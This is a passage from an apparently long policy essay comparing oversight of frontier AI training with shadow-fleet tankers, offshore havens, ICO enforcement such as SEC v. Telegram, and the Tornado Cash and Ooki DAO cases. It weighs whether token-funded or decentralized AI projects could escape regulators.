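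Sanctions therefore took away Russia's deniability, but the oil still reaches buyers. Wickenden estimates that Russia earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude in October 2026, the most since at least January 2022, largely because prices had risen. The fleet survives because a large state protects it and other countries let it unload. China received 30 percent of its cargo and India 15 percent, and KSE Institute could not identify the destination of another 47 percent. Western insurers and classification societies had been chokepoints for owners who wanted access to Western ports, but owners who didn't need those ports found substitutes within about three years, although the new insurers may not pay for an accident.

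### Havens for AI

*Offshore*, an essay that the security scholar Brian Nussbaum wrote for Lawfare before most of today's AI rules existed, predicts that AI companies will copy offshore finance (Nussbaum, 2023). He imagines a firm that wants to flood a neighboring country's election with generated falsehoods. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from Ireland, on data from a country with weak privacy law, in a Brazilian data center, and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each country sees only its own part. Nussbaum argues that if shipowners could escape regulation with huge and easily tracked ships, governments will find virtual assets even harder to control.

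The history of port inspections weakens that argument. Governments tightened control over foreign-flagged ships mainly because the ships kept coming back to their harbors, rather than because they were easy to track. Control over an offshore developer would likewise depend on how often it has to come back, and to whom. Nussbaum himself noted that the most capable systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, and he expected trouble mainly as models became smaller and spread to less cautious organizations. He also expected governments to make technology companies police their customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applies this idea to companies that rent out computing power, which could verify customers, keep records and cut off those who break the rules. The main risk it identifies is that providers or their customers will move to countries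 with lower standards, so it recommends coordinating rules across countries.

Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, who study law and technology, have modeled how such moves and countermoves might unfold. In their model, a government first decides whether to regulate AI. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or strengthens enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad, as the EU has done for AI systems whose output is meant for use in the Union. Companies can then adapt or leave the market. The possible outcomes for a country are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. Compliance is most likely when evasion costs more than following the rules, or when companies fear that stricter rules will follow.

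Countries also respond to one another, which can lead to four international outcomes:

- **Several local regimes** coexist, and governments accept some arbitrage.
- **Harmonization** brings the rules together by treaty or mutual recognition.
- **One jurisdiction's rules** become the world standard because companies find it cheaper to build a single product.
- **Full fragmentation** forces companies to make separate products or abandon some markets.

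*AI regulation* (2025), the journal article behind the model, describes the underlying trade-off. Differences between countries' rules encourage arbitrage, but a country that enforces its own rules against everyone splits the market. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and to cooperate only selectively. They doubt that the EU will set the world standard.

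Tankers show why that doubt is reasonable. The double hull spread partly because an owner can't remove it between an American voyage and an African one, but a developer can easily offer one version of a model in Europe and another elsewhere, or hold a release back from Europe, as Meta and Apple have done. The threat of stricter enforcement also works only if a company loses something by leaving a market, so it would have little effect on a token-funded project without paying customers.

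The United States is the most prominent country to have courted developers with light rules. Lancieri and colleagues read President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which removed several of his predecessor's AI safety measures, as an invitation for developers to move there. The US government's June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models complicates that reading. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes AI development and contains no fines, and the Japanese government has said it wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Dubai also appears in industry testimony as a place where founders might go.

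Saudi Arabia has come closest to a flag system for data centers. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft law that would let some data centers on Saudi soil operate under foreign law. The draft was meant to reassure foreign governments and companies about their data, not to attract unregulated training. But if a host country let customers choose that law freely, a data center could change its legal nationality much as a ship does.

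Companies have used the threat of havens to argue against rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. It replies that China, the rival usually named in such warnings, regulates too. Baidu had to delay its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months during the mandatory security assessment. This reply is stronger for China than for small states, which could offer a lenient legal home without an AI industry of their own.

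A legal address alone is less useful to an AI developer than to a shipowner, though. A ship carries its own machinery wherever it trades, so Liberia only had to supply a registration. A state that hosts frontier training also has to provide electricity and chips, and it needs American permission to import the best chips. Gulf states can offer money and electricity, but they would lose a great deal if Washington withdrew that permission.

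### Ports for a model

Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, proposes an equivalent of the port inspection in UNU's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026). Developers would keep auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored a model, and countries would demand these "governance passports" before admitting it to their markets. The passports resemble the certificates that a ship's master shows an inspector, and they could work the same way for companies that sell access to their models. A government can also order local businesses, app stores and payment firms to stop dealing with a provider that has no passport.

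A tanker has to enter port to deliver each cargo, so inspectors can stop a delivery by detaining the ship. Once a developer releases open weights, anyone can copy them, and seizing one copy has no effect on the rest. The shadow fleet needs a harbor in China or India that will take its oil, whereas a download needs only one server online somewhere. Inspectors would also have nothing to hold as security for damage. If thousands of strangers trained a model that nobody owns, anyone it harmed could be in Oman's position after the Caroline Bezengi ran aground.

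Before a model is released, its development is harder to move than a ship. A data center can't move to a friendlier jurisdiction in the middle of a training run, and the government of the country where it stands can inspect it at any time. If the work is spread over several countries, each government can stop only the part on its own territory, but more governments have a chance to act.

Frontier developers also have to keep returning to suppliers that governments can reach, much as a tanker has to return to port every few weeks for as long as it trades. A model that is among the best in the world today will not be for long, so a project that wants to stay at the frontier has to find chips, electricity and money for each new run. It is therefore much easier to release a single model beyond anyone's control than to remain at the frontier while staying beyond anyone's control.

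## The 2017 wave of token sales

A developer could try to pay for each training run by selling tokens. The largest experiment with this kind of fundraising took place in 2017 and 2018, when hundreds of startups sold newly created tokens to strangers over the internet. People called the sales initial coin offerings (ICOs), after initial public offerings, in which companies first sell shares on a stock exchange. The relevant rules were securities laws, which in most countries require anyone raising money from the public to register the sale and disclose the state of the business.

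### From white paper to exchange listing

An ICO usually began with a white paper that described a product, which in most cases did not exist yet, and explained what its token would be for. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman et al., 2019) illustrates ICOs with an imaginary soda company. Instead of selling shares, its founders sell "Colacoin" and promise that their future vending machines will accept nothing else. If people want the soda, they will need the coins, and early buyers can sell theirs at a profit. The founders keep control of the company and its profits.

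The founders then wrote the token as a program on a blockchain, usually Ethereum. Most followed a template, ERC-20, which let existing wallets and exchanges handle the new token. Many sold a first batch to large investors at a discount. In the public sale, anyone could send ether, Ethereum's currency, to the program's address and receive tokens automatically, with no underwriter checking the founders' claims.

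The last step was listing the token on an online exchange. A venture capitalist may wait years to sell a stake in a startup, but an ICO buyer could often resell within weeks, which made it much easier to raise money for a product that did not yet exist.

Estimates of the total vary. The listing site CoinSchedule counted 453 ICOs that raised $6.58 billion in 2017, and another 684 that raised $17.47 billion in the first half of 2018. Robinson (2019) puts the 2017 figure at $5.1 billion and notes that no issuer that year registered its sale with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Issuers reported the amounts they raised, and listing sites rarely checked them. CoinSchedule's list also left out Tron, a project that raised $70 million. Because buyers mostly paid in cryptocurrency, whose price swung widely, dollar totals also depend on the conversion date. By the end of 2018, prices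 had collapsed and the boom was over.

### What buyers got for their money

In a 2020 paper, the finance scholars Sabrina Howell, Marina Niessner and David Yermack studied more than 1,500 ICOs that had together raised $12.9 billion. They judged success by whether the issuer later hired more people and avoided failure. Issuers did better when they disclosed more, committed credibly to the project (for example, by delaying the founders' right to sell their tokens) and showed signs of quality such as earlier venture funding. The scholars also found that an exchange listing led issuers to hire more, using a method meant to separate the effect of a listing from the quality of the project.

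Advocates of ICOs argued that buyers didn't need securities law, because a token's program would enforce the founders' promises. Cohney and colleagues tested this on the 50 largest ICOs of 2017, which had raised about $2.6 billion. They compared the projects' white papers and marketing with their published code, which they could audit for 45 of the 50.

| Promise to buyers | Issuers that made it | Issuers whose code enforced it |
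|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of tokens | 40 | 29 |
| Destroy some tokens later, to make the rest scarcer | 19 | 12 |
| Make insiders wait before selling | 36 | 11 |

Twelve of the fifty projects also kept the power to change a token's rules after the sale, and eight of the twelve did not tell buyers. Polybius, for example, could propose a new version of its program that took effect after three days for every holder who did not opt out. Its white paper promised payouts tied to earnings, but buyers could not confirm that the code included them because part of it was readable only by machines. The team later built a different product from the one it described.

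Tokens whose issuers promised to make insiders wait earned higher returns than tokens without such a promise. Whether the code enforced the promise made no consistent difference to returns, so buyers seem not to have minded when it didn't. By January 2019, eleven of the fifty projects had not released even a trial version of their product.

Filecoin, which planned to pay strangers in tokens for spare disk space, is the closest predecessor of today's token-funded computing networks. It raised about $257 million in 2017, about three years before its network opened in October 2020. An AI project could also raise money that far in advance, but nothing in a token's code would make the team spend it on training, or train the model it had advertised.

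### The first enforcement cases

American regulators relied on *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court decision about a company that sold strips of Florida orange grove along with a contract to tend the trees. Under the Howey test, a transaction is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others, regardless of whether they receive shares, tokens or something else.

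The SEC first applied the test to tokens in a report on The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Buyers paid about $150 million in ether for its tokens and expected a share of the earnings from projects the fund would back, according to National Law Review's *SEC Report of Investigation Concludes that DAO Tokens Were Securities* (2017). The SEC (2017) concluded in July that the tokens were securities and that the law applies whether the issuer is an ordinary company or a "decentralized autonomous organization". It brought no charges and presented the report as a warning to the industry. Later cases took up the harder question of how a court can hold such an organization liable.

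China acted more abruptly. On 4 September 2017 its central bank and six other agencies declared ICOs illegal fundraising, ordered them to stop and told issuers to refund buyers. Exchanges stopped trading in China or left the country, and Binance, which had opened that summer, moved to Japan and became the largest exchange in the world. Public sales inside China ended, but ICOs elsewhere raised more in the year after the ban than they had before it.

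Kik, a Canadian messaging company, sold its tokens that same month. The company had lost money for years, and its managers expected it to run out of money in 2017, according to the SEC's complaint (2019). Kik raised about $100 million from buyers in the United States and other countries but did not sell in Canada after hearing from a provincial regulator (Sherry, 2020, *Kik agrees to $5M penalty for unregistered ICO*). A federal court ruled in September 2020 that the sale was an unregistered securities offering, and Kik agreed to pay $5 million.

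Block.one ran the biggest sale. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2019), a legal blog, the company was registered in the Cayman Islands and had operations in Virginia and Hong Kong. From June 2017 to June 2018, it auctioned 900 million tokens on its own website to fund EOS, a planned rival to Ethereum. Buyers could resell the tokens freely, and soon did. The Block's *Block.one agrees to pay $24M penalty for unregistered EOS ICO* (2019) reports that the sale raised $4.1 billion. The SEC (2019) observed that Block.one kept selling for nearly a year after the DAO report, including to Americans. Block.one settled for a $24 million penalty, about 0.6 percent of the proceeds, without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

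Both companies sold tokens openly, under their own names and with published addresses, and the SEC had publicly explained its reading of the law in 2017. They could still raise the money because a token sale takes days or months, while an enforcement case takes years. Block.one's penalty was small enough for the company to be closer to a fee than a deterrent.

### SEC v. Telegram

Telegram, the messaging app that the brothers Pavel and Nikolai Durov launched in 2013, had about 300 million monthly users by 2020 and no revenue. In 2018 it sold the right to receive 2.9 billion Grams, tokens for a blockchain it had yet to build, the Telegram Open Network (TON). *Opinion and Order* (Castel, 2020), a court ruling on the sale, sets out the terms. In the first round, 81 buyers paid $850 million at about $0.38 per Gram. In the second, 94 buyers paid another $850 million at about $1.33. All were wealthy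 individuals or institutions, and they paid in dollars or euros. Thirty-nine of them were American and supplied $424.5 million, a quarter of the total.

Telegram's formula would have priced a Gram at about $3.62 when the network launched, more than nine times what the first buyers had paid. Those buyers had to wait three to eighteen months after the launch to resell, while second-round buyers could sell immediately.

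American law lets companies sell unregistered securities privately to wealthy investors, and Telegram claimed that exemption. It argued that only its purchase agreements were securities and that the Grams themselves would be a currency, like Bitcoin, so the 175 buyers could resell them to anyone. The SEC (2019) disagreed and obtained an emergency order on 11 October 2019, less than three weeks before Telegram's deadline to deliver the tokens.

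Castel sided with the SEC on 24 March 2020. He treated the purchase agreements, the Grams and the expected resale as a single scheme. He reasoned that nobody would pay $1.7 billion merely for a means of storing or transferring value. The buyers had bought at a steep discount to resell to the public, which would value Grams because of what Telegram was going to do. Telegram had promised to build a Gram wallet into its app, and its offering documents described a foundation, with both Durovs on the board, that could buy Grams to support the price. In January 2020 the company announced that it would have no control over TON and that Grams wouldn't make anyone rich, but the judge gave more weight to what it had told its investors.

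He also said that a cryptocurrency used and run by a decentralized community, with no common enterprise behind it, would probably not be a security under the test. The SEC did not claim that Bitcoin was one. The founders of a token-funded AI network might hope to fit the same description, but Bitcoin never had to raise $1.7 billion in advance. People who put up that much before anything exists will want to know who is going to build it, and a team they trust to do so is a common enterprise in the Howey sense.

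### Why the order covered buyers abroad

Telegram then asked Castel to confirm that his injunction covered only its American buyers. Both Telegram companies were foreign, most of the buyers and money came from outside the United States, and foreign law governed the foreign buyers' contracts. The company cited *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision that confines American securities law to securities listed on American exchanges and transactions made in the United States.

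On 1 April, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Telegram Group Inc. et al*, Castel (2020) refused to exempt Telegram's foreign purchasers from the injunction. He wrote that the security was the whole scheme, which included resale on a public market where Americans would probably be among the buyers. A contract signed in London or Dubai was therefore only the first step in that scheme.

Telegram offered to forbid foreign buyers from reselling to Americans and to block American addresses in its wallet. Castel doubted that either measure would work. TON was designed to let people trade anonymously, so nobody could tell whether a purchaser was American. Users could deny having an American address or use a wallet made by someone else. According to the legal blog Fintech and Digital Assets (2020), the SEC had also said that Telegram checked its buyers' identities so loosely that it didn't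 know who currently held the rights to Grams.

Anonymity, which token projects often present as protection from governments, helped the court justify a worldwide order. Telegram would have had a much better case for launching elsewhere if it had shown that it could keep Americans out.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks. Castel also faulted Telegram for raising the point too late, because it had seen the SEC's proposed wording more than five months earlier without objecting. He left the question of foreign reach open for a final judgment, but the parties settled first.

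Telegram offered to repay investors 72 percent of their money immediately, or 110 percent if they waited until April 2021, according to Aris (2020), in *Russian internet guru Pavel Durov cancels the TON blockchain project*. Pavel Durov abandoned the project on 12 May 2020. The Block's *Telegram founder Pavel Durov says the firm's TON blockchain project is 'over'* (2020) quotes his explanation that the United States can close any bank account through its control of the dollar and can have Apple and Google remove an app. An American injunction has no force of its own in Dubai, but Telegram needed banks and app stores that were subject to American law.

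Telegram settled with the SEC in June 2020 and accepted a judgment for $1.224 billion, less whatever it repaid to buyers (*Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty*, 2020). The $1.224 billion was 72 percent of what Telegram had raised. By January 2020 the company had already spent $405 million on the blockchain and on running its app.

| Issuer | Raised | When the SEC sued or settled | Cost to the issuer |
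|---|---|---|---|
| Kik | $100 million | Almost two years after the sale | $5 million |
| Block.one | $4.1 billion | Fifteen months after the sale ended | $24 million |
| Telegram | $1.7 billion | Before buyers received their tokens | $1.224 billion to return, plus $18.5 million |

The SEC was able to stop Telegram's offering because the company had not yet delivered its tokens. Block.one's tokens were already trading by the time its case ended, and an order against the company could not have recalled them.

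The injunction bound Telegram, but other people had its code. *Telegram gives up on the Telegram Open Network* (Gerard, 2020) reports that a separate network called Free TON launched as Telegram was withdrawing. Another group of developers carried on a second version, which Telegram later built into its app. That version's token was still trading in March 2025, when its price rose 24 percent on news that Durov had returned home to Dubai during a French criminal investigation (McGrath, 2025, *TON surges 24% as Telegram founder Pavel Durov returns home to Dubai*). The court recovered most of the investors' money and kept Telegram from launching the network, but it had no means of removing the software.

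### Token sales under current law

The SEC changed its position after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. It dropped several large cases, including one against the exchange Coinbase, and its new chair, Paul Atkins, said in July 2025 that most crypto assets are not securities. In March 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued joint guidance that sorts tokens into five categories and lists sixteen as digital commodities, according to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an article from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

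The guidance gives issuers more freedom, but it can't overturn Howey. A team that raises money by promising to build something may still be selling an investment contract, however its token is later classified. Courts don't have to follow the guidance, and a future commission could withdraw it.

A statute would be more durable. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a bill on the structure of crypto markets, by 294 votes to 134 and sent it to the Senate. The House text would give the CFTC most of the authority over digital commodities. It would also let a project raise up to $75 million a year from the public without full SEC registration if it made certain disclosures.

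The European Union regulates ordinary token sales under a single law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), whose rules on these sales have applied since the end of December 2024. Anyone offering such a token to the public must be a legal entity, notify a national regulator, and write a white paper with prescribed contents and publish it. The regulator doesn't approve the white paper in advance, but the issuer is liable for misleading statements, and retail buyers generally have fourteen days to withdraw. Small offers, such as those below €1 million a year, are exempt from the white-paper requirement.

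MiCA also exempts tokens that a network creates automatically to reward people for maintaining its ledger or validating transactions. The drafters had networks like Bitcoin in mind. An AI network that pays contributors in new tokens for training a model would have to find another exemption or argue that training counts as maintaining the ledger, which is doubtful.

Wu points out that an AI token can be a means of payment, a reward for work and a speculative asset at different times, so regulators would have to keep reclassifying it. Both the American guidance and MiCA recognize that a token's function can change, but neither makes it easy to tell when it has.

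### Whether a legal sale brings the issuer inside the rules

A lawful way to sell tokens gives a project less reason to hide, and the EU's MiCA regulation makes the issuer identify itself. A foundation raising €500 million from Europeans to train a large model would have to publish its name and address and a description of the project before the sale, probably long before the model crossed the EU AI Act's compute threshold. The AI Office would then know whom to contact. An American issuer whose token avoided registration would leave less information on public record.

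Securities regulators, however, check whether buyers have been told the truth about what they are buying. An accurate white paper about a dangerous model would satisfy MiCA, just as an accurate prospectus for a coal mine satisfies stock-exchange rules. Token law could help an AI regulator find a developer, but it would not limit what the developer trains.

Law firms already sell AI projects a standard structure. Nestor Dubnevych, a co-founder of the legal-services company Legal Nodes, recommends dividing the work among separate legal entities. A development company, perhaps in Delaware, Britain, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, employs the engineers and receives venture capital. A foundation in, for example, the Cayman Islands or Switzerland looks after the network and its treasury, and a subsidiary in the British Virgin Islands or Panama sells the tokens. He also advises projects to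 verify buyers' identities and block those from restricted countries. Legal Nodes profits from complicated structures, so his advice is partly an advertisement, but it does show what legal arrangements a cautious issuer can buy.

Such a structure is open regulatory arbitrage, because it puts a project's money under offshore law and its staff under the law of an ordinary jurisdiction. It also separates the entity that holds the money from the one that trains the model, so a regulator that fined the development company might collect little. Courts can sometimes disregard such divisions, as Judge Castel did when he treated Telegram's separate transactions as one scheme.

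### How much AI projects have raised

Token sales by AI projects have been small so far. Gensyn, which is building a network for training models on other people's computers, held an auction in December 2025. It offered 3 percent of its tokens at prices that valued the whole supply at no more than $1 billion, so it could raise at most $30 million. Two years earlier, it had raised $43 million in a venture round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Sahara AI, another blockchain project, raised about $8.5 million in a public sale in 2025, after raising $43 million from venture investors the year before. Dubnevych lists recent funding rounds of $10 million for PIN AI, $25 million for Nexus Labs and $50 million for Nillion.

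Some projects instead sell nodes, which give buyers the right to run part of the network and earn tokens for it. 0G, which describes itself as an operating system for decentralized AI, has raised money this way.

Market values give a misleading impression of how much money token projects have raised. Wu values all the tokens of Bittensor, the largest AI network of this kind, at $3.4 billion, and those of Render, which rents out graphics chips, at $900 million. These figures are the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and most of that value never reached the projects. Bittensor held no initial sale and pays contributors through emissions, the method that funded the language model Covenant-72B. Token holders also lack the protections that shareholders have. When Ocean Protocol left an alliance of three AI token projects in October 2025 in a dispute over roughly $84 million in tokens,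 there was no established body of law to settle it.

OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. Each round exceeds the roughly $24 billion that CoinSchedule counted for all ICOs combined in the eighteen months from January 2017.

A single training run costs far less than that. Supplying 10^26 FLOP would take 32,000 H100s running for ninety days, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million, before staff, data, experiments and failed runs. Gensyn's auction could have paid for about a fifth of such a run, and Block.one's sale for almost thirty. However, Block.one raised its billions from the public in a boom, and a developer that needs money for every new model would have to find buyers after the boom as well.

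## Tornado Cash, Ooki DAO and software without an owner

Telegram gave up its blockchain because a court could order the company and its founders to stop. Some crypto projects try to avoid having anyone a court could order to stop. Their founders publish a program on a blockchain, hand the remaining decisions to token holders or give up control entirely, and argue that nobody runs the service. In August and September 2022, American agencies challenged that argument in the cases of Tornado Cash, a program that mixed users' deposits to hide where the money came from, and Ooki DAO, a trading platform that its token holders governed by vote.

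### Sanctions on a program

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev were among the developers who put Tornado Cash on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. The next year they gave up the power to change or remove its core programs, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. After that, the programs ran by themselves and anyone could use them. One user donated to Ukraine's war effort through Tornado Cash so that Russian hackers could not trace the gift. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit, also used it.

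On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added Tornado Cash to its list of parties Americans may not deal with. The Treasury alleged that users had laundered $7 billion through it, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*. Six users sued. A Texas district court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit reversed the ruling in November 2024.

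The appeal depended on the meaning of "property" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law behind most American sanctions. The act lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett (2024) wrote in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can at least keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force. The Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that people can own rights in everything the regulations list, and that these programs were neither contracts nor services.

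The ruling covers only programs that nobody can change. Developers can disconnect a changeable program, so someone can own it and the Treasury may be able to block it. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that some legislation on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that make decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain, requires their programs to be changeable, which could bring them back within the sanctions power. Willett also left open whether Tornado Cash was an entity that the Treasury could list, and suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law.

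The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The Texas court declared the sanctions unlawful the next month and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

### What the sanctions did to use

The program never stopped working, but most people stopped using it. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) followed its transactions from January 2020 to December 2023 in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 after them, and withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341. The project's token lost about 60 percent of its value within days. The comparison of deposits and withdrawals doesn't adjust for that year's slump in crypto prices, but the drop was sudden enough that the sanctions probably caused most of it.

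Much of the sanctions' effect seems to have come through two kinds of companies. Tornado Cash's main websites went offline, so users had to operate the program without them, and some exchanges began blocking transactions with the listed addresses. The sanctions did not deter the remaining users for long. After a first wave of withdrawals, the money in the program rose above its earlier level for every deposit size except the largest, which held most of the value.

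The program also depended on Ethereum. Firms called builders assemble pending transactions into blocks, and twelve of them built about 79 percent of all blocks in the period. If all twelve had refused Tornado Cash transactions, the program would have been very hard to use. They didn't, and the share of blocks with such transactions generally rose. That changed somewhat in August 2023, when the district court upheld the sanctions and large builders began leaving the transactions out. Two builders then accounted for over half of the blocks that still included them. These blocks paid lower fees than others, so Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the builders still including the transactions acted on principle rather than for profit.

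American sanctions mainly bind Americans, so even full compliance would not have ended the use of Tornado Cash. But companies with something to lose complied once a court had made the law clear, and access to the supposedly unstoppable program came to depend largely on two firms.

### The developers

The Fifth Circuit's ruling protected the code but not its developers. Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions, and in May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023.

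In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). The jurors could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors asked to retry him in October 2026 on those two counts, which carry up to forty years in prison. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla set the retrial for 26 April 2027 because she has yet to rule on Storm's request for an acquittal. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for crypto finance, expects appeals to follow.

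The dispute is about how much control a developer must have before he is responsible for what others do with his program. Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service that Roman Sterlingov operated, was an easier case. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. Roman Storm could not alter Tornado Cash's core programs after 2020, so prosecutors stressed the website and other parts that the founders still ran. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that one prosecutor implied at an April 2026 hearing that even people whose money had mixed with criminal money might be liable. The head of the DeFi Education Fund complained that the government still misunderstood the technology.

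Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, but the department later sought the retrial. Developers of open software can't yet tell what the law allows.

### Ooki DAO and its token holders

Ooki began as an ordinary company, bZeroX LLC, founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. Its platform let anyone with an Ethereum wallet place leveraged bets on crypto prices. The company charged fees, never registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and did not check customers' identities. It held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and move customers' money. In August 2021 the founders transferred the keys to a DAO, whose token holders then voted on how to use them. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

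In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO. The DAO had no address, so the agency delivered its complaint through the help chat box and discussion forum on its website. Someone soon acknowledged the lawsuit in a forum post. Four organizations, including the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm, told the court that the DAO was a technology and that suing it was like suing the internet.

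Judge Orrick (2022) ordered the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as well, because both still held tokens. Eight days later, he ruled that delivery through the forum had been sufficient (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, 2023).

The Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) gives Orrick's reasoning. California law recognizes an unincorporated association when two or more people join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. The token holders were people who had consented, since anyone who did not want a say in the platform could sell. Their common purpose was to govern it, which was lawful because a trading platform is legal if it follows the rules. California courts also ask whether fairness requires them to recognize the group. Orrick found that it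 did, since the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible". He also rejected the objection that the DAO was only a technology. The CFTC could have sued the company for how it used the administrator keys, so it could sue the group that now held them.

The CFTC counted as members of the DAO only people who had voted with their tokens, but Orrick thought that holders who never voted were probably members too, since the power to vote was the only reason anyone had given for holding the token.

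Nobody defended Ooki in court. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that anyone who did risked being identified as a member and held personally liable. In June 2023 Orrick ruled for the CFTC by default. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) imposes a penalty of $643,542, the statutory amount for three violations, and a permanent injunction. It also requires Ooki's website to be removed, which Orrick thought might be the only way to give the injunction any effect. The order applies to companies that host the site or register its domain name, according to the CFTC (2023).

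Orrick had authority over the DAO because token holders had voted from the United States and the founders had promoted the platform there. A group with no American members, users or promoters would be harder to sue. The judgment is also weak precedent because no defendant argued the other side.

Private lawsuits are a greater danger to members than the CFTC's penalty. Customers who lost about $1.7 million in a 2021 theft sued the same organization under its earlier name, bZx DAO. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let them pursue the claim that its token holders were general partners. Each general partner can be liable for all of a partnership's debts. In November 2024 another California judge let a similar claim proceed against Lido DAO and three venture firms that had invested in it.

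### Companies that can freeze, refuse or disconnect

Stablecoin issuers such as Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC) can freeze the balance at any address. Circle froze about $75,000 at Tornado Cash addresses when the Treasury sanctioned them. Tether declined to do the same without an instruction from law enforcement, and did not adopt a policy of freezing sanctioned parties' balances until December 2023.

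Tether has since frozen more money than Circle. The compliance company AMLBot counted about $3.3 billion in frozen USDT from 2023 through 2025, against $109 million in USDC. USDT's larger size explains only part of the gap, which comes mostly from policy. Tether often freezes money at the request of police, while Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens and to do so when lawfully ordered.

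Exchanges are the other main point of control. Most large economies require them to identify their customers and report suspicious transfers. A project that sells tokens on such an exchange therefore has an account in somebody's name. If it sells only on permissionless platforms, it still has to find a buyer with dollars, and that buyer usually got them through a bank or an identified exchange account.

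### Sanctioned money that still moves

A lot of money still gets past these controls. The analytics company Chainalysis estimated that illicit crypto addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, two and a half times the previous year's total, and attributed most of the rise to sanctioned parties.

Much of that growth came from Russia. The United States sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. In March 2025 American and European authorities seized its web domains and servers, and Tether froze about $28 million in its wallets. A successor, Grinex, took over its customers and compensated them in A7A5, a token that tracks the ruble. Deposits at a sanctioned Russian bank back the token, so American and European officials cannot order its issuer to freeze anything. Chainalysis counted $93 billion in A7A5 transactions in less than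 a year. That figure counts the same tokens each time they move, so users hold far less.

North Korea has moved stolen crypto without the help of a friendly issuer. Chainalysis estimates that its hackers stole about $2 billion in crypto in 2025, most of it from the exchange Bybit in February. Eleven days after that theft, Bybit's chief executive reported that investigators and companies had frozen only 3 percent of the money. The thieves had already exchanged most of the rest for bitcoin, largely through THORChain, a permissionless exchange whose operators kept it running.

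In Russia's case, as with the tankers that moved to the Russian flag, sanctions pushed the business away from companies that obey the US government and toward a state that protects it. The sums are far larger than the roughly $140 million needed to rent chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

### A training project with bills to pay

Tornado Cash survived the sanctions because its core programs had no staff or suppliers to pay. A network that trains a large model has to pay for chips and electricity every day until the run ends. Someone must also choose the data, decide which contributors' work to accept and fix the code when it fails. Whoever can do those things has the kind of control that made it possible to sue Ooki DAO.

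The project's token holders would be exposed to liability as well. If the token carries votes, people who lend their computers in return for tokens could count as members of the association, even if they never vote. Large investors have the most to lose from that, and they would probably insist on a foundation or company to limit their liability. Such an entity has directors and a registered address, which gives regulators someone to contact.

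Sanctions would reach most of the project's purchases. American cloud companies and chip owners would have to refuse its money, and a stablecoin issuer could freeze any coins the project had not yet spent. The project could try to pay in a token like A7A5, but only suppliers willing to hold rubles would accept it. A company that rents out thousands of advanced chips also has more to lose than the traders who move stolen bitcoin.

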